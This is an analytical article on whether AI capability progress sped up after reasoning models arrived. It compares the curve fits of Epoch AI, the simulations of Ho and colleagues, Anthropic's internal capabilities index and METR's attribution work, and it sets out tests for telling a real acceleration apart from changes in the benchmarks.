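The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure. One was a straight line, which means steady progress. Another could have a breakpoint, a date at which the slope changes, if the data justified the extra complexity. A third fitted separate lines to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and to all other models. The other five curved upwards, the most extreme reaching infinity at a finite date.

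The researchers compared the curves by fitting each one to the data up to a certain date and measuring how well it predicted the next six months. They then added the next observation and repeated the process. This guards against overfitting, since a curve with a spurious bend may fit the past well but should predict later models badly.

On three of the four measures, the two separate lines predicted best overall. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as other models had. Epoch therefore links the acceleration to the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. Several of the upward-bending curves predicted nearly as well, so the data support an acceleration but don't determine its exact size or shape.

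More frequent releases could also make progress look faster by adding more points to the recent part of the chart. Epoch's broad conclusions held when it repeated the analysis with daily values interpolated between record-setting models, and again when it used only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts on it and no external tools, and recent training has not focused on those conditions. The benchmark also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a change.

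Epoch adds that the three accelerating measures are concentrated in programming and mathematics. Software can check answers in these fields, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning, and developers have targeted them. The acceleration could therefore be real on these tasks but much weaker on work that is hard to check.

### How soon a simulated acceleration shows up

In a real series, no one knows for certain whether or when progress accelerated, so Ho and colleagues tested their method on artificial data. They simulated models whose capabilities improved along a straight line and then suddenly improved twice as fast, while the difficulty of new benchmarks kept rising steadily. They generated noisy benchmark scores from these values, then estimated the capabilities from the scores alone. Finally, they fitted a line with one breakpoint to the leading models' estimated capabilities,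 estimating the breakpoint's date from the data, and counted an acceleration as detected if the later slope exceeded the earlier one by a set factor.

With moderate noise, the method detected the doubling within two to three months if all models accelerated. Raising the noise from half the normal level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. A fourfold or eightfold acceleration was only slightly quicker to detect than a doubling.

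The method also raised false alarms in an average of 38 percent of simulations without any acceleration, and the rate ranged from 14 to 54 percent depending on the noise and the length of the series. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that progress has really accelerated, and the method always detects a real acceleration. An alarm then raises the probability only to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.38), or about 40 percent. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate.

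Even that false-alarm rate doesn't account for most of the problem with changing instruments, because the simulated benchmarks became harder at a constant rate. Real designers respond to stronger models with harder tests and more frequent revisions. A more demanding simulation would keep progress constant, follow the actual release dates of benchmarks, and include filtering and faulty answer keys. It would show how often changes in the benchmarks alone cause false alarms.

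On real scores, the method put a breakpoint in spring 2024. The slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, a factor of 1.95, just short of the threshold of 2. The estimated break came several months before reasoning models became common, so either the date is imprecise or reasoning models don't fully explain the acceleration.

### Anthropic's internal index

Anthropic uses the AECI, its own version of the Epoch index, to watch for an acceleration in its models' capabilities. It introduced the AECI in the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The scores aren't comparable with Epoch's because too few results connect Anthropic's internal benchmarks to the public ones. Both scales give Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points, but a one-point difference may not mean the same thing on each.

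Anthropic takes the best configuration of each model, keeps only models that set a new record, and fits one line before a chosen breakpoint and another after it. The slope ratio is the later slope divided by the earlier one. It ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on which of the three models before Mythos Preview marked the breakpoint. The wide range is unsurprising because the later line is fitted to very few models and Mythos Preview's score was uncertain.

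Other benchmarks also point to an unusual jump. Epoch AI built an index from cybersecurity tests alone and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, compared with two to three months for GPT-5.5.

At first, the slope ratio can't distinguish a single jump from faster growth. Suppose an index rises by 12 points a year and then gains an extra 6 points at once, just after the breakpoint. Six months later it has risen by 12 points, a rate of 24 a year, so the ratio is 2. After eighteen months it has risen by 24 points and the ratio has fallen to 1.33, whereas it would have stayed at 2 if the growth rate had doubled.

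The results for later models looked more like a single jump than an acceleration. In June, Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5 about as far above the old trend as Mythos Preview had been, and concluded that the gains were not compounding. In July, Claude Opus 5 also scored above the trend, and Anthropic called the picture "not conclusive". By September, after testing Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic thought that Mythos Preview had shifted the whole trend line up once without speeding up later progress.

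METR's ratio of 1.9 doesn't necessarily contradict this. METR measured growth since October 2025, a period that includes the jump, while Anthropic asked whether later models were pulling further away from the old trend. A single large jump can produce both results. However, METR also considered evidence other than the index, and reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

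### Whether AI caused the acceleration

Even a real acceleration may have nothing to do with AI doing research. Anthropic gave four reasons in April for not attributing the jump to it:

- Interviews with the people involved traced the identifiable gains to human research.
- A model's score reflects the work that went into building it, so Mythos Preview's own contribution to research had yet to appear.
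- Staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive, but research also needs computing power. Anthropic calculated that this would speed up overall progress by less than a factor of 2.
- Several early claims that the model had made major discoveries shrank on closer inspection.

Outsiders can't check the first reason, because Anthropic keeps the details of the research secret. METR later told Anthropic that the fourfold productivity estimate might be too high, which would strengthen the third reason.

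By November, METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, though it thought other factors had probably played a part in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also calls it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

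Anthropic uses the index mainly to rule out an AI-driven acceleration, reasoning that there can't be one if overall capabilities are not accelerating. This reasoning holds only if the index covers the abilities that matter for research. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that an unreleased Anthropic model was only 1.5 points ahead on the index, about a month of progress. But on a test of how well models could replace Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8 percent, compared with 54.8 for Mythos Preview and 50.3 for Mythos 5. A model trained for research could speed up AI development considerably while scoring barely higher on a general index.

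### Whether several measures share one error

Agreement among Epoch's three measures is weaker evidence of acceleration if the same error affects all of them. The mathematics index and the Epoch Capabilities Index share benchmarks, including FrontierMath, whose faulty problems Epoch corrected two months after running its analysis. All three measures also compare reasoning models that write long answers with older models that wrote short ones, so part of the faster trend may reflect more computation per answer.

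The measures are constructed differently, which rules out some explanations. METR fits each model's time horizon separately, so a badly chosen link model can't distort the horizon. The mathematics index uses results on individual questions. If no model can solve a faulty question, the fit assigns it an extremely high difficulty and it has little effect on the estimates for the models, whereas averaging that question into a benchmark score would create a false ceiling.

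Epoch's WeirdML V2 index showed no acceleration, even though it uses nearly the same statistical model as the mathematics index. The statistical model evidently doesn't produce an acceleration from every set of scores.

These differences make it unlikely that links between benchmarks explain the whole acceleration, but they don't rule out errors that come from the models and tasks themselves. If developers mainly train for tasks with checkable answers and evaluators mainly test on them, every measure will rise faster than general ability. Comparing models at equal cost would help with the concern about higher spending per answer, but Epoch's analysis doesn't adjust for cost.

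A scale that stretches its upper part also makes recent progress look faster. A smooth stretch should produce a gradual bend in the trend rather than a sudden break, but the two are hard to tell apart with only a few record-setting models.

### Tests that separate the two explanations

A trend measured on a single version of a benchmark doesn't depend on links between versions. In the example with four links a year, the slope within each version would still be 1.0, which would show that the increase to 1.4 came from the links. Each version may be current for only three months, so evaluators would need to run older models on it to get a usable trend. Links can't explain Epoch's result for METR's time horizons, which uses only version 1.1 of the suite. A single version can still mislead if the human times for its longest tasks are too high. WeirdML V2 is also a single version, and it shows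 no acceleration.

Evaluators can run a fixed panel of models from different dates, such as one leading model from each half-year, on both the old and new versions of the instrument. If the same models show an acceleration on both versions, the change of version can't be the cause. The panel should also keep the same companies, because the best score can accelerate even when no company's progress does. Suppose company A starts at 140 points and gains 10 a year, while company B starts at 130 and gains 20. The best score rises by 10 points in the first year, when B catches up with A, and by 20 points each year after that.

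The mix of companies also affects revenue growth. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Much of the increase came from Anthropic, which was growing tenfold a year and making up more of the total, while OpenAI grew three- to fourfold. For capabilities, the choice of companies changes METR's ratio from 1.9 to 1.4. To explain the difference, METR suggested that either Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. If the first explanation is right, the ratio of 1.9 is too high.

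An evaluator can remove one connecting model or benchmark at a time and re-estimate the slope ratio. If removing one benchmark lowers the ratio from 1.9 to 1.2, the result depends on that benchmark. Epoch left out individual models and periods of time, which tests for unusual releases but not for a faulty benchmark. Anthropic removed whole families of benchmarks and groups of models. The upward bend remained, but its size varied considerably.

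In a placebo test, the evaluator calculates the slope ratio at dates when nothing special happened. If 7 out of 20 such dates give a ratio as high as the one at the suspected break, the break is unremarkable. The dates on which the benchmarks changed are also worth testing. Anthropic ran a related check by refitting its index at each past release with only the data available then, to see whether every new model had looked like a break at the time. Its account of the method doesn't include the results. The simulations by Ho and colleagues are another kind of placebo test, and the false-alarm rate of 38 percent makes their own estimate of 1.95 weak evidence.

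**Vintages compared over time.** Saved editions of an index show whether the scores of unchanged models have moved. Anthropic's system cards make a small comparison possible:

| Model | June 2026 | July 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 161.29 | 161.3 | 159.46 |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | 162.1 | 160.73 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | – | – | 161.98 |

In the September edition, Mythos 5.1 is 2.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 and 1.3 ahead of Opus 5. With the older models' scores taken from the July card, it would be 0.7 points ahead of Mythos 5 and very slightly behind Opus 5. The changes in the older models' scores are well within the error bars, but they are as large as the differences between the models.

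The three published analyses have run only some of these tests:

| Test | Epoch AI | Ho and colleagues | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| One version only | Passed for METR's time horizons; no acceleration on WeirdML V2 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Fixed panel | Partly: similar result with three companies' main releases, but no retests across versions | Not reported | Partly: follows only its own record-setting models |
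| Leaving out links | Left out models and periods, not benchmarks | Left out benchmarks for the overall trend, not for the acceleration | Bend remained, but its size varied |
| Placebo breakpoints | Not reported | 38 percent false alarms in simulations | Ran a related check without publishing results |
| Vintages | Not reported | Not reported | Old scores moved by up to 1.8 points |

Epoch's finding has the best support of the three because one of its measures avoids links. The finding could become stronger or weaker if Epoch repeated the analysis with the corrected FrontierMath problems and the current index. Anthropic's estimate is more relevant to its safety threshold but harder to check, since outsiders would need Anthropic's internal benchmark scores to refit the index.
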